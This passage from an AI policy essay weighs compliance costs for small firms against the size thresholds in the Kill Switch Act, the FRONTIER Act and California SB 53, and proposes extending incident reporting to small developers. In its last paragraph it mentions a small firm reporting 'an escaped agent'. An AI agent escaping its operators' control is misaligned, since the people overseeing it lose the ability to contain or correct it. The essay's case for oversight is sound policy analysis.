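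The other common objection is that rules hurt small firms, because much of the work of complying is the same whatever a firm's size. If that work costs $5 million a year, it comes to 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Large companies may even welcome a rule that they can easily afford and a new competitor can't. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry had already complained about the audits and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft of the federal bill.

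The size thresholds resolve much of this objection. The Kill Switch Act exempts any company that earns less than $500 million from a covered system. The FRONTIER Act applies yearly audits only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and the ongoing assessments only to those that have spent $10 billion.

Some basic duties in the FRONTIER Act, however, have no revenue threshold. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report before releasing the model and tell the government about critical incidents. Few small firms can afford to train such a model. But the bill counts the original training run as well as later changes, so it isn't clear whether a start-up that adapts another company's very large open-weight model would also have to comply. Lawmakers could clarify this by adding a sentence to the bill.

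Exempting small firms also leaves a gap. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more laws. A small firm could report an escaped agent in an afternoon, but a full audit might use up its annual budget. Lawmakers could therefore extend the reporting duty to small developers of capable models and require audits only of large developers.
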